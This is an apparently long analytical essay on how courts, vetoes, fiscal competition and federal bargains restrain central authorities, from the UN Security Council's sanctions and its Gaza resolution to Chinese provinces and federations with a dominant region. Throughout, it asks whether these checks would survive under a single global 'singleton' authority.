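In October 2001 a committee of the Security Council put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of al-Qaeda's supporters, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or heard his side. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freezing regulation as it applied to him, because it violated his rights to a hearing, to judicial review and to property. The judges insisted that they were reviewing only the EU regulation, not the Council's decision. The EU then sent him a summary of the reasons for his listing and kept the freeze.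 In 2013 the Court ruled for him again, because nobody had produced evidence for any of the reasons that were specific enough for him to answer.

Gordon, in *The United Nations Security Council and the Emerging Crisis of Legitimacy*, uses European rulings like these to support the charge that the Council had overreached. The rulings also put the Council's sanctions at risk in European courts, which led it in 2009 to create an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal from people on the al-Qaeda list. Before that, a single committee member could keep a name on the list by objecting to its removal. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. Kadi came off the list this way in 2012.

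Reversing the default this way probably helped people on the list more than any statement of principle did. But the ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State, and people on the Council's other lists have a weaker procedure. The Institut de droit international (2017) cites a General Assembly declaration that the rule of law applies to the UN's main organs. The principle is welcome, but no court enforces it.

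### Gaza and the end of general lawmaking

Pleuger's prediction held for about 15 years. The Council adopted another general resolution on terrorist financing in 2019, but Wang finds that the Council has largely stopped legislating over the past decade, partly because of the resistance to resolution 1540. Hou (2023), who defends the Council's lawmaking, also counts its resolutions on migrant smuggling as legislation, although the main one concerned ships off Libya.

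Rivalry between the permanent members has made new rules very hard to pass. In 2020 a quarrel between the United States and China delayed the Council's first resolution on COVID-19 until July. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a draft resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, which a 1967 treaty already forbids. A rival Russian draft on weapons in space failed the next month, with seven votes for and seven against.

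The Council can still grant sweeping powers over a single territory. On 17 November 2025 it adopted resolution 2803 on Gaza by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza* (2025), the resolution welcomed a Board of Peace, part of President Trump's plan for the territory, and authorized it to set up an international force. The authority expires at the end of 2027 unless the Council acts again, and the Board must report every six months.

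Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025) explains that Washington wanted to give the UN as little control as possible, but sought a resolution because many of the states it had asked for troops refused to send them without a UN mandate. The resolution never mentions Chapter VII, but it authorizes "all necessary measures", the usual wording for permitting force. Its list of tasks ends with an implied-powers clause covering any others that may be necessary to carry out the plan, and these powers are subject to hardly any supervision.

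JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See* (2026) points out that Trump chairs the Board personally and for an indefinite term, so the Council has lent its authority to a body it does not staff and cannot review. The Global's *Co-regulation or Outsourcing?* (2026) finds few safeguards in the resolution and says it is unclear who would be liable for any harm. The legal scholar Ralph Wilde told Middle East Eye that the resolution is ultra vires and void because it violates the Palestinians' right to self-determination, and Shah (2026), in *The Board of Peace*, also argues that it is illegal. Its defenders in the Council, including Panama's delegate, who called the perfect "the enemy of the good", argued that the ceasefire needed support at once.

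A year later the Board had achieved little of this. In November 2026 it warned the Council that the ceasefire was at risk, according to Arab News' *Board of Peace delivers bleak report on Gaza, warning of ceasefire collapse* (2026). At the end of that month Israel agreed to admit a first contingent of the force, with troops from Morocco and Uganda. AsiaOne's *Board of Peace officials brief Trump and UN on Gaza developments* (2026) reports that Israel was still keeping out the Board's civil administration and that Hamas had not disarmed. The Board's authority looked almost unlimited on paper, but its officials could not enter Gaza without Israel's permission.

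### What held the Council back

No court has annulled a Security Council resolution. But some people on one sanctions list did get a hearing through the law, and legal arguments helped protect existing treaties in resolution 1540. Most of the other restraints on the Council came from votes, or from states that refused to do what it asked.

The veto has blocked far more than the courts have, but it protects the five permanent members and their allies much better than anyone else. Permanent members can also use it against good proposals as easily as bad ones. And although the veto restrains the Council, it doesn't stop the strongest members from acting without the Council's authorization, as the United States and Britain did when they invaded Iraq in 2003.

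Weaker members can also sometimes end a measure that has an expiry date, by refusing to renew it. In 2002 the Council shielded peacekeepers from prosecution by the International Criminal Court for a year if their countries had not joined the court. The Council renewed the exemption once, but in 2004 the United States could not find nine votes for another year and gave up.

States have also limited the Council by withholding money and cooperation. France and the Soviet Union kept refusing to pay for the peacekeeping forces after the 1962 opinion. Under the Charter, a state two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly went almost a whole session without formal votes to avoid applying this rule. In 1998 African governments announced that they would stop enforcing the flight ban on Libya unless the Lockerbie suspects could be tried in a neutral country.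 Within three months this pressure led the United States and Britain to agree to a trial in the Netherlands, a compromise that the International Court of Justice had not obtained.

Compliance with resolution 1540 has been patchy for less dramatic reasons. In 2016 the committee that monitors it looked for 64,076 possible measures, or 332 in each of 193 states, and found a little under half. Some governments lacked the staff or the money, and others had more urgent problems than nuclear smuggling. That is a poor result for a resolution meant to close every gap, but the shortfall left governments much room to set their own priorities.

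The European judges could unfreeze Kadi's money only because the Council could not freeze it itself and had to ask the EU to do so. In *Tadić*, the ICTY judges wrote that the UN lacks the resources to act directly, and that it acts through its members only "for want of such resources." A singleton would have those resources. It could close a bank account anywhere in the world without asking a government, so there would be no local order for a local court to annul.

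A singleton would have no veto either, unless its founders wrote one into the charter. The five powers got their vetoes in 1945 because the UN could not have worked without them, and each still has an army and could leave. Units beneath a singleton could hold a formal veto, but they could not threaten force or withdrawal if the center ignored it.

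## Why a center that can protect property can also seize it

A singleton that can protect every bank account in the world from thieves can also close any of them. Weingast (1995) described this in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* as a dilemma for every market economy, because a government strong enough to enforce contracts is also strong enough to take its citizens' wealth. Even if the government never takes anything, people who expect to lose what they build will build less.

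Weingast, a political scientist, thought one kind of federalism had solved this problem in some of the richest countries in history. That solution relies on competition between governments, which a world authority would not face.

### When seizure pays

Suppose a merchant owns goods worth 100 and earns 10 a year by trading them, of which the government takes 5 in tax. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent income of 5 a year is worth 5 / 0.10 = 50 today. A government that seizes the goods and uses them up gains 100 and loses future taxes worth 50, for a net gain of 50.

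The seizure may also frighten other merchants. In general, it pays if

V > T/r + L

where V is the value of what the government takes, T the yearly tax it gives up, r its discount rate, and L the present value of the tax it loses on everyone else's investment. Here L has to exceed 50, which means driving away more than one other merchant of the same size.

A province can easily lose that much. If it has a hundred other such merchants and two of them move next door, it loses 10 a year in revenue. That loss is worth 100, twice what the province gained from the seizure. Merchants under a world authority have nowhere to move. They may trade less or hide their goods, but if that reduces the authority's revenue from the other hundred by only half a percent, the loss is worth 25 and the seizure is still profitable.

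### Five conditions

Weingast's first two conditions define a stable federation, and the other three make it "market-preserving":

1. At least two levels of government rule the same people, and each has a defined area of authority.
2. This division is self-enforcing, meaning that each level does better by respecting it than by breaking it.
3. The units have the main responsibility for regulating the economy.
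4. Goods, workers and capital can move freely between units in a common market.
5. Governments face hard budget limits, so nobody rescues a unit that overspends, and the center cannot cover its own spending by printing money.

The third and fourth conditions work together. A unit that overtaxes its firms loses business to its neighbors only if firms there can sell across the border. With trade barriers, each unit would have a captive economy, much as an unlimited national government does.

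*Federalism, Chinese Style*, a 1994 working paper by Weingast, Qian and Montinola, pointed out that a country has many lower governments but only one national government, so competition can discipline the lower governments but not the center. The second condition has to restrain the center, which could otherwise take back the lower governments' powers and then interfere in the market. The paper called a government's reputation "hardly sufficient" without institutions that balance power.

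### England and the United States

Weingast supported the theory with economic history. In England after the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer control local economies, and local magistrates largely decided how strictly to enforce old restrictions on trades and apprenticeships. Many new manufacturers set up in northern towns and villages where enforcement was lax. In the nineteenth-century United States, the states did most of the regulating while the Supreme Court struck down their barriers to trade. Congress also upheld the budget limits when it refused to take over the debts of eight states that had defaulted in the early 1840s after borrowing heavily for canals and banks.

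These histories show how the mechanism could work, but they are weak evidence that it caused the growth, because Weingast chose countries that had grown rich. A Hoover Institution essay on Russia counts India, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico among the federations that did much worse. The essay argues that poor federations lack one or more of the conditions. That may be right, but it is easy to find a missing condition once you know a country stayed poor. England is also an awkward example of a federation, since no law prevented Parliament from overruling a magistrate.

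Later American history suggests that property can be fairly safe without all five conditions. Congress took over much economic regulation after the 1930s, which considerably weakened the third condition, but mass confiscation did not follow. Courts, elections and the separation of powers still restrained the center. Another Hoover Institution essay names France as a country that limits its government mainly through such checks and balances.

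Strong protection for property can also be unjust. In 1860, the law in the American South treated about four million people as property. The Thirteenth Amendment freed them in 1865, after the center had won a war, and their owners received no compensation. Founders who made the center unable to override property rights would also prevent it from freeing people held as property.

### China's provinces

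China was the most surprising case. Its economy had grown about 9 percent a year for fifteen years, though it had no independent courts and hardly any private property law, and its ruling party had confiscated most private businesses in the 1950s. Weingast and his coauthors argued that the provinces had become strong enough to restrain the central government.

Under contracts introduced in 1980, each province agreed on how much revenue to send to the center and kept the rest. By the early 1990s, 19 of the 35 provinces and cities with such contracts kept every extra yuan of local revenue they raised, so their governments had good reason to want local business to prosper. Townships and villages owned many of the new firms and could not keep rescuing them. In 1989 about three million of these firms went bankrupt or were taken over, while the state bailed out almost all of its own loss-making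 companies.

The provinces also learned from one another. One prefecture in Hunan had set up tax posts on its border to stop goods flowing into richer Guangdong. After it removed them in 1988, the new trade brought in far more tax than the posts had. But Weingast and colleagues admitted that China lacked a proper common market. In 1985, Jiangxi tried to keep its pork cheap by taxing hogs that left the province, and farmers raised far fewer hogs in response.

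Jin, Qian and Weingast (2004), in *Regional Decentralization and Fiscal Incentives*, tested the argument about incentives with data on provinces over time. An extra yuan of provincial revenue went with about 0.17 yuan of extra provincial spending before the reforms and about 0.75 yuan afterwards. In provinces whose contracts let them keep more of each extra yuan, non-state businesses grew faster and state companies were reformed more. In the version published the next year, Jin and colleagues added that both sides had largely kept to the contracts.

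This is good evidence that provincial officials had a financial stake in growth, but weaker evidence that the stake caused the growth, because Beijing did not assign contracts at random and could favor provinces it already expected to do well. It also cannot show whether the provinces could have stopped Beijing from canceling the contracts.

### Who protected the reforms

The best test of whether the center could reverse China's reforms came after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. Conservatives in Beijing were at their strongest, and Premier Li Peng tried to take investment and financial powers back from the provinces. The governor of Guangdong refused, and other governors followed. Weingast and his coauthors considered this the best single sign that the center could no longer undo the reforms. They added that in 1992 Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader,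 used support from the southern provinces to restart the reforms.

In *Did Government Decentralization Cause China's Economic Miracle?*, Cai and Treisman (2006) found no convincing link between decentralization and China's success. They thought the policies that produced growth came from a contest between pro-market and conservative factions in Beijing, each with allies in the provinces. The center often started reforms itself or sent people to spread them. In 1985, for example, it put a reformer in charge of the party in conservative Shandong. Guangdong's defiant governor, Ye Xuanping, was soon in a ceremonial post in Beijing.

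The dispute is partly about how to interpret Ye's story. Li Peng's plan failed, as Weingast's theory predicts, but the center could still remove Ye, who had opposed the plan. A governor whose career depends on the center can win an argument when the center is divided, but will probably lose when it is united. Cai and Treisman seem more persuasive on this point, though their account does not show that the financial incentives were unimportant.

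Xu (2010), in *The Institutional Foundations of China's Reforms and Development*, takes a position between the two, describing a "regionally decentralized authoritarian system" in which the center controls appointments while lower governments run most of the economy and can start, divert or resist reforms. On Xu's account, decentralization mattered, but the center kept the power to end it.

### China since 1994

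Beijing used that power in 1994, when a tax reform replaced the contracts and gave the center three quarters of the new value-added tax. The center's share of government revenue rose from 22 percent in 1993 to 56 percent in 1994. Yet the 1994 working paper reported that centralizing to collect more revenue had already become too costly for Beijing to attempt.

Beijing guaranteed each province its 1993 revenue, so a defender of Weingast can reply that this change was negotiated. But the provinces still lost most of the extra revenue that was supposed to motivate them, and the economy kept growing by roughly 10 percent a year until 2010. This is evidence that the fiscal contracts were not the main cause of growth.

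Local governments came to rely heavily on selling land rights, which brought in 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 but only 4.9 trillion in 2024, after the property market collapsed. Many had also borrowed through companies they controlled. In November 2024 Beijing approved a plan worth about 10 trillion yuan to refinance their hidden debts, so the limits on their budgets had also weakened. The Wire China's *China Must Rein In Local Governments* (2024) argues that decentralization was essential early on but that further reform requires the center to reassert control.

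Private firms in China have learned how exposed they are when the center changes its policy. Liu and Weingast describe how Beijing had, in effect, left online marketplaces, the largest of them run by Alibaba, to settle disputes and prevent fraud because China's legal system was weak. In November 2020, days after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, regulators stopped the share sale of its sister company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. The next year China's antitrust authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, and the government banned companies that tutored children in core school subjects from making a profit. Shareholders in the tutoring firms lost most of their money, although the state took none of their shares.

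The central government had respectable reasons for some of this, since Ant lent on a huge scale while risking little of its own money, and parents complained about the cost of tutoring. But no province could protect the firms, even where it had gained from their success.

Beijing later tried to reassure investors. President Xi Jinping met Ma and other entrepreneurs in February 2025, and a law promising private firms equal treatment took effect that May. Foreign direct investment had fallen from about 1.2 trillion yuan in 2022 to about 830 billion in 2024, according to government figures. The property slump and the quarrel with the United States explain part of the fall, but China's leaders had some reason to fear that investors would go elsewhere.

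### Where competition protects nobody

Competition between units can fail even when the center behaves well. The best-known argument for this is Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman's *Does Federalism Preserve Markets?* (1997). Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism* quotes their conclusion that federal systems will not work as Weingast predicted "under a range of plausible conditions", and that more decentralization may then reduce efficiency.

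One such condition is that the property cannot move. A software firm can leave a province that exploits it, but a farmer cannot move the farm. Somin warns in *Libertarianism and Federalism* that subnational governments can exploit the owners of immobile assets, especially land. This matters for cultural diversity because a community attached to a holy site or an ancestral territory is easier to exploit than an investor who cares only about returns.

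Officials may also gain more from something other than growth. A governor who expects to leave office in two years may prefer a bribe now to a larger tax base later. Voters, too, may want a smaller role for markets, and Adler (2013) argues that competition need not favor free-market policies if a regulation makes residents better off.

Units can also compete by helping firms break the center's laws. *State corroding federalism* models regional governments that attract capital by shielding firms from central tax collectors, regulators and bankruptcy courts. In the model, this weakens the center and usually leaves most people worse off. The paper's examples come from Russia, China and the United States.

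It is also unclear whether two levels of government that tax the same firm restrain each other. The Hoover essay on checks and balances says they do, because each loses revenue if the other taxes the firm too heavily. The essay on Russia describes the opposite, with both levels taking as much as they can and overburdening firms. Either can happen, because a level of government will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do the same. Otherwise it may as well take its share before the money is gone.

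A strong central government can be the best protection a business has against a predatory local government. In China, some local governments short of money have sent police into other provinces to freeze the assets of private firms there. Moving to a neighboring province does not protect a firm from this, and in 2025 Beijing began a campaign to stop such abuses.

### A protector that nobody can leave

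A global authority could provide much of what Weingast's theory requires. It could keep trade open between units and refuse to bail out those that overspent. Investors could move between units, so competition would still discipline local rulers, perhaps better than it does now.

The second condition, that the division of powers enforces itself, fails first. Guangdong had some leverage over Beijing because China needed growth to compete with its neighbors and because foreign capital could stay away. Units beneath a singleton would have no foreign investors to give them leverage. They might still all refuse to cooperate at once, as in repeated-game models of federations, but this could not weaken the center against a rival, because it would have none. The limit on the center's budget would probably fail next. If the center issued the world's only currency, it could take wealth by printing money,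 and savers would have no foreign currency to switch to.

A singleton's patience would help protect property only if the singleton would otherwise use up the goods it seized. Its defenders might reply that it would protect its reputation because it expects to last. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a ruler who expects to stay in power, whom he called a "stationary bandit", does better by taxing people moderately than by robbing them. In the merchant example, a center with a discount rate of 4 percent values the tax stream at 125, more than the goods themselves. But if the center could run the business as well as the merchant, it would collect all 10 a year by seizing the goods, instead of 5 in tax. A more capable center could do this more often.

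Reputation also protects owners in general better than it protects any particular group. Between 1536 and 1541 Henry VIII closed the monasteries of England and Wales and took their land. Other landowners had little reason to think they were next, and many bought the land from him. A center could likewise seize the property of one unpopular religion without frightening other owners, as long as they could tell they were safe.

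Another reply is to give the center a larger share of the gains. If it took 8 of the merchant's 10 a year, that income would be worth 80 at the original discount rate. Seizing the goods would then gain it only 20, and every other merchant it drove out of business would cost it 80. But this makes property safer mainly by giving the center most of its value in advance. Spreading ownership among the officials, soldiers and voters on whom the center depends may work better, because they would lose money if it started confiscating. Local officials in China defended the reforms partly for this reason. Spreading ownership would not restrain a center that needed no one's help.

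Finally, a center might be so rich that it had no use for anyone's wealth. It would then have no financial reason to seize the merchant's goods, but it would also lose nothing if every merchant stopped trading, so even a slight motive of another kind could be enough for it to seize property. It might want the land for a laboratory, or dislike what the merchant's profits paid for. China's government, for example, stopped Ant's share sale for reasons other than a need for money.

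## What keeps a federation stable

Weingast's second condition is that a federation's division of powers must be self-enforcing. Political scientists who study when that is possible usually start by asking why independent governments would join a federation.

### Riker's bargain

In *Federalism* (1964), the American political scientist William Riker described every federation as a bargain between politicians. Those who propose it want to control more territory but can't or don't want to conquer it. Those who accept it give up some independence in return for protection or a share of the gains. Volden (2004), in *Origin, Operation, and Significance*, notes that Riker traced these bargains to military and expansionist motives, such as fear of a common enemy.

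The American states of 1787 fit Riker's account well, since Britain still held forts on their territory and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to their trade. But a common enemy doesn't explain why states would choose a federation over an alliance, which would let them keep more of their independence. Belgium is harder for Riker to explain, because it became a federation in 1993 to settle a quarrel between its own language groups and faced no foreign threat at the time.

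Units beneath a singleton would have no foreign enemy. They might still share a danger, such as a pandemic, but Riker's bargain also requires the center to want something the units can refuse to provide, such as soldiers.

### Free-riding and domination

*Self-Enforcing Federalism* (de Figueiredo and Weingast, 1997) argues that every federation faces two dangers. The units may free-ride on a common defense that others pay for, or the center may overwhelm the units and take their powers and money. Preventing one makes the other more likely, because an army that can collect unpaid taxes can also collect taxes nobody agreed to.

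Units can sometimes cooperate without a center. Suppose that in each round every unit can pay 1 into a common fund, that the fund turns each 1 into θ, and that all units share the result equally. A unit that pays nothing saves 1 and still gets its share, but the others can threaten to stop contributing for good. If everyone can see who has paid, this threat works in a group of up to

n* = θ(1 − δ) / (1 − θδ)

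units, where δ, the discount factor, is the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. With θ at 1.5 and δ at 0.6, the largest workable group has six units. If δ falls to 0.5, it has three. If θδ is 1 or more, a group of any size can cooperate, but only while everyone can see who has paid.

When the group is too large or shirking is hard to see, the units need a center to collect contributions and punish shirkers. The model describes such a federation with six quantities:

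- z is the power the units give the center.
- q is the chance that a unit's failure to contribute comes to light.
- f is the fine for not contributing.
- θ(z) is what a unit gains from each 1 the center spends on it, which rises with z but by less and less.
- c(z) is the cost to a unit of leaving, for example by fighting a war, which rises with z by more and more.
- x is the part of each contribution of 1 that the center spends on the units instead of keeping.

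Contributing costs a unit 1, so it contributes only if q, the chance of being caught shirking, times f, the fine, is more than 1. If one shirker in four gets caught, the fine must exceed 4. The original model holds f fixed, but a more powerful center could presumably impose larger fines, so the condition becomes q × f(z) > 1, where z is the center's power. A center with too little power can't enforce contributions, and the federation breaks up. A center with too much power can keep nearly everything, because the units would be worse off leaving than staying.

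### A worked example

A simplified version of the model shows how the cost of leaving affects the bargain. It has one unit, with δ at 0.9 and θ at 1.5, and assumes that the unit's contributions are hard to observe without a center. It also assumes that a center that breaks the bargain keeps the unit's whole contribution and at once pockets the exit cost c, perhaps as a payment for letting the unit go in peace. (In the original, the center receives c one round later.)

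Staying gives the unit 1.5x − 1 in each round. Leaving costs it c once, which at this discount factor is equivalent to losing 0.1c in every round. The unit therefore stays if

x ≥ (1 − 0.1c) / 1.5.

The center keeps 1 − x in each round if it honors the bargain. Breaking the bargain gives it 1 + c once, which is equivalent to 0.1(1 + c) in every round. The center therefore keeps faith if

x ≤ 0.9 − 0.1c.

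| Cost of leaving (c) | Least the unit will accept | Most the center will give | Can a bargain last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Yes, but with little room |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Only at exactly 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.10 | No |

As the loss from leaving grows, the unit will accept less, but the center's gain from breaking the bargain grows faster. Once that loss exceeds 7, no value of x satisfies both sides. Above 10, the unit can't credibly threaten to leave, because giving up 1 in every round for nothing in return would total only 10. It therefore stays and obeys with no bargain to protect it.

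When leaving is free, the center can stably return any share from 0.67 to 0.90 to the units, and a constitution can affect which share they get. If the units agree beforehand to act together whenever the center returns less than 0.90, they can hold the center to that share. De Figueiredo and Weingast also find that a center will exploit units unequally. If leaving is harder for small units, Rhode Island would get less from the union than California. A center that designs the federation itself will give itself as much power as the units will tolerate.

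A bargain is much easier to keep when the center is patient, because seizing a single contribution is hardly worth losing a long series of later ones. If δ is 0.99 for both sides and c is 7, any share between 0.62 and 0.92 can last, and the range doesn't close until c reaches 97.

This works only while the center needs those contributions. Suppose a contribution of 1 is worth only 0.5 to the center because it can make most of what the units supply. However patient the center is, it loses if it gives back more than 0.5, but the unit still needs 0.62. If contributions are worth nothing to the center, anything it gives back is a loss, and the loss looks larger to a more patient center. The result is similar if the center can take contributions by force, since it keeps receiving them after it breaks the bargain.

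In the model, the center cares only about its own income. A center that wanted the units to flourish might be generous without needing anything from them, but the units would then depend on its goodwill.

### Small breaches and imperfect safeguards

Federations usually form because their regions differ, and Switzerland has lasted with plenty of differences. Political scientists still often blame such differences when a federation fails. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, argues that even governments with identical preferences would be tempted to cheat, in three main ways. The center can encroach on the units' powers. A government can shirk its share of the common work. And a unit can shift its burdens onto others, for example by lobbying for a federal tax that falls mostly on its neighbors.

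Suppose ten governments share power. Each one that follows the rules adds 0.2 to everyone's payoff, including its own, while one that breaks them adds 1 to its own payoff only. If all ten follow the rules, each gets 2. If one breaks them, it gets 2.8 and the others get 1.8. If all ten break them, each gets only 1. The threat of retaliation can keep them following the rules if they can see what the others are doing.

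Governments in a federation can often see only the results of each other's actions. A province may send the center too little tax because its officials were lax or because the harvest failed, and punishing every shortfall would punish honest governments too. In Bednar's model, governments therefore retaliate only when the total falls below some threshold, so small breaches can go unpunished. This fits what Dardanelli and colleagues found, that most centralization happened in small steps.

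Retaliation also harms the government that uses it. In *The Safeguards of Federalism* (2008), Bednar points out that this harm makes retaliation useless against minor breaches, and that threats can quickly escalate. A province is unlikely to secede over one intrusive rule about school meals, but it may accept a hundred such rules one at a time.

The Articles of Confederation, which Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2008) uses as an example, left the American states with little except retaliation to hold one another to their obligations. Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone, and in the 1780s they paid well under half of what it requested. A state that withheld its own money in protest only worsened the shortage. Rhode Island alone blocked a federal import duty in 1782, and New York blocked another in 1786. When indebted farmers rebelled in Massachusetts that year,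 Congress could not pay for troops, and private donors helped fund the militia that suppressed the rebellion.

Elections let voters remove leaders who overreach, but Bednar argues in *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* that they can also encourage encroachment. For example, suppose voters will re-elect a president whose results score at least 8. If the center's own work reliably scores between 6.5 and 7.5, the president is going to lose. Taking over the schools would score only 4 on average, but if the result could fall anywhere from −2 to 10, it would give the president a one-in-six chance of reaching 8. A president who already scores 9 has no reason to take that risk, so elections restrain successful leaders better than those who expect to lose.

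Courts can deal with breaches too small for retaliation, but they depend on others to enforce their rulings. Bednar (2008), in *Constituting the Robust Federation*, concludes that no safeguard is sufficient by itself and that a good constitution combines several so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. Schnabel adds negotiations between governments as another safeguard, but finds that they protect some federations better than others.

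If three safeguards each stop 60 percent of breaches and fail independently, only 6.4 percent of breaches get past all three. A singleton could keep all the usual institutions, but if the center appoints the judges, counts the votes and runs the negotiations, one failure may disable all three safeguards. In the worst case, the safeguards would always fail together, and 40 percent of breaches would succeed, as if there were only one safeguard.

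### Parties that connect the levels

Riker thought the main protection for American states was a decentralized party system, in which national leaders could not control state politicians. *Designing Federalism* (Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova, 2004) also puts parties at the center of its theory. It argues that clauses dividing powers are only "parchment barriers" unless politicians have a personal reason to respect them, so designers should also consider how the central government is organized and, above all, how election laws shape parties.

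On this view, the most useful parties are integrated ones, in which national and local politicians need each other. Presidential candidates depend on local organizers to bring out voters, so they have reason not to humiliate the organizers' states. A governor who shares the party's label, and may want to be president one day, is likewise discouraged from wrecking the union. Frequent elections to many offices at every level help create such parties.

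This account seems plausible for American politics, but a federation can hold together without integrated parties. Belgium's main parties had all split along language lines by 1978, and the country has remained united since.

Parties can also hold a federation together by command. The Soviet, Yugoslav and Czechoslovak federations lasted for decades, as Hughes (2017) points out, and all collapsed soon after communist rule weakened. Their ruling parties controlled regional leaders through discipline and power over their careers, so the regions had little real autonomy. A singleton could manage its units the same way, and it would have no electoral reason to respect them unless its leaders needed votes.

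### Federations with one dominant region

Hale (2004), in *Divided We Stand*, studied federations since 1945 that had at least one region set aside for an ethnic group. Fourteen had a "core ethnic region", meaning one with more than half the country's population or a share at least 20 percentage points larger than that of the next largest region. Seven of those 14 collapsed into civil war or broke apart, while none of the 13 other federations did.

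Hale gives three reasons why a dominant region is dangerous. Its government can become a rival to the center, because it speaks for so many of the country's people. Smaller regions can't trust the center's promises, because the dominant region may force the center to break them. And people in the dominant region can easily imagine doing without the rest of the country.

Hale's clearest example of a rival government is the Russian Republic, which had about half the Soviet Union's population. In June 1990, under Boris Yeltsin, it declared its laws superior to Soviet laws, and it later withheld revenue from the central government. After a failed coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991, the republic took over many central institutions. That December, it joined Ukraine and Belarus in declaring the Soviet Union at an end.

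In Yugoslavia, Serbia had 42 percent of the population and Croatia, the next largest republic, had 20 percent. Serbia took control of two self-governing provinces in 1989 but kept their seats on the country's collective presidency, which gave it and its ally Montenegro four of the eight votes. In late 1990 Serbia secretly had its bank issue more than a billion dollars' worth of Yugoslav money, a blatant case of burden-shifting. In May 1991 its bloc stopped Croatia's representative from taking his turn as president. Croatia and Slovenia declared independence in June, and the wars that followed killed more than 100,000 people.

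Nigeria can be compared before and after it divided its large regions into smaller states. At independence in 1960, its Northern Region had about 55 percent of the population, and distrust of the north helped lead to the Biafran war of 1967 to 1970. The government replaced the regions with 12 states in 1967 and later created more. Nigeria has since had coups and serious local violence, but no second war like Biafra's.

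If seven of Hale's 27 federations had collapsed at random, the chance that all seven had a core region would be about 1 in 260. That figure overstates the evidence because the cases are not independent. Three communist federations fell in the same upheaval, and Nigeria at different periods accounts for three of the 27. Later evidence is mixed. Serbia and Montenegro, which had a core region and was still intact in 2004, split in 2006, as Hale would have predicted. Ethiopia has no core region and did not collapse by his definition, but by some estimates a war in its Tigray region from 2020 to 2022 killed several hundred thousand people.

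Founders of a global federation could follow Hale's advice by dividing the largest countries into several units. Under a singleton, no region could become a rival government. But if the singleton had grown out of one powerful country, smaller units would still have reason to fear that it would put that country's wishes before its promises to them.

### Whether autonomy calms or feeds secession

How well federations have done depends on what they are compared with. Filippov and colleagues consider federalism "not a notably successful governmental form", citing the American Civil War and the repeated failures of democracy in Nigeria. *Ethnofederalism* (Anderson, 2014) finds that federations with ethnic regions have succeeded more often than not since 1945. *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict* argues that the failures generally happened where no other system could plausibly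 have worked either. This is a fair warning against blaming federalism for the conflicts that led countries to adopt it, though nobody can observe how another system would have done.

Granting autonomy could still make a conflict worse. It gives regional nationalists offices and budgets, and leaves the center with fewer powers to offer in later negotiations. It also makes deadlock at the center easier to bear, so politicians feel less pressure to compromise.

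Vandenberghe and Maréchal (2026), in *The paradox of federalism and its many (friendly) faces*, looked for these effects in Belgium, which transferred powers to its regions and language communities in six reforms agreed between 1970 and 2011. Support for independence among Flemish voters was 2.5 percent in 2003, after five of the reforms. It rose to 11.9 percent in 2010, during a long deadlock over the sixth, and fell to 6.4 percent in 2014, after the parties had agreed on it. Political violence also became rarer.

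Flemish nationalist parties nevertheless won half the seats in the Flemish parliament in 2024. Many of their voters don't seem to want independence. In 2014, fewer than 11 percent of voters for the N-VA, the largest of these parties, supported independence. The N-VA itself has become more moderate, and its former leader, Bart De Wever, is now Belgium's prime minister. Vandenberghe and Maréchal conclude that there is little evidence that autonomy escalated the conflict.

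Belgium is a rich democracy that is unusually hard to split, because both language groups have a claim to Brussels, a mostly French-speaking city surrounded by Flanders. Its experience may not apply to poorer or more violent countries. A singleton would have less to fear from autonomy than Belgium did, since no unit could secede against its will. It might therefore grant more autonomy than an ordinary state would, though it would also lose less by revoking that autonomy.

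### Conditions under an overwhelming center

The table considers a center that can defeat any unit, stop any unit from leaving, and do without everything the units supply.

| Stabilizing condition | Does it survive an overwhelming center? |
|---|---|
| A common enemy gives governments a reason to unite | No, though natural dangers remain |
| The center can detect and punish free-riding | Yes, more easily than in any federation so far |
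| The center needs the units' contributions | No |
| Units can leave at a bearable cost | No |
| The center values the future | Perhaps, but patience doesn't protect units it has no need of |
| Units agree on what counts as a breach | Yes, but they can't punish one |
| Several independent safeguards back each other up | Only if the center chooses not to control them |
| Parties make central and local politicians depend on each other | Only if the center's leaders need votes |
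| No region dominates the others | Yes, if founders draw the borders carefully, but the center still dominates them all |

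## Self-government under a center that could end it

In the formal model, no bargain protects units that cannot resist or leave and that supply nothing the center needs. Yet some communities close to that position have governed themselves for generations, while others have lost most of what the center promised them. Native nations in the United States, Hong Kong, Finland's Åland Islands and the religious communities of the Ottoman Empire all lived under a center that could have defeated them by force, at least for most of the period. They were closer to living under a singleton than states that join a federation as equals are.

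### Native nations in the United States

By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a constitution, a legislature and courts, and their treaties with the United States recognized their territory. Georgia then passed laws to divide that territory among its counties and annul Cherokee law. The president said he had no power to stop Georgia, so the Cherokee sued as a foreign state. In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Chief Justice Marshall called the tribes "domestic dependent nations" and said their relation to the United States resembled that of "a ward to his guardian".

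The next year the Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but the federal government still wanted the Cherokee gone. In 1838 soldiers began forcing some 16,000 of them west, and perhaps 4,000 died.

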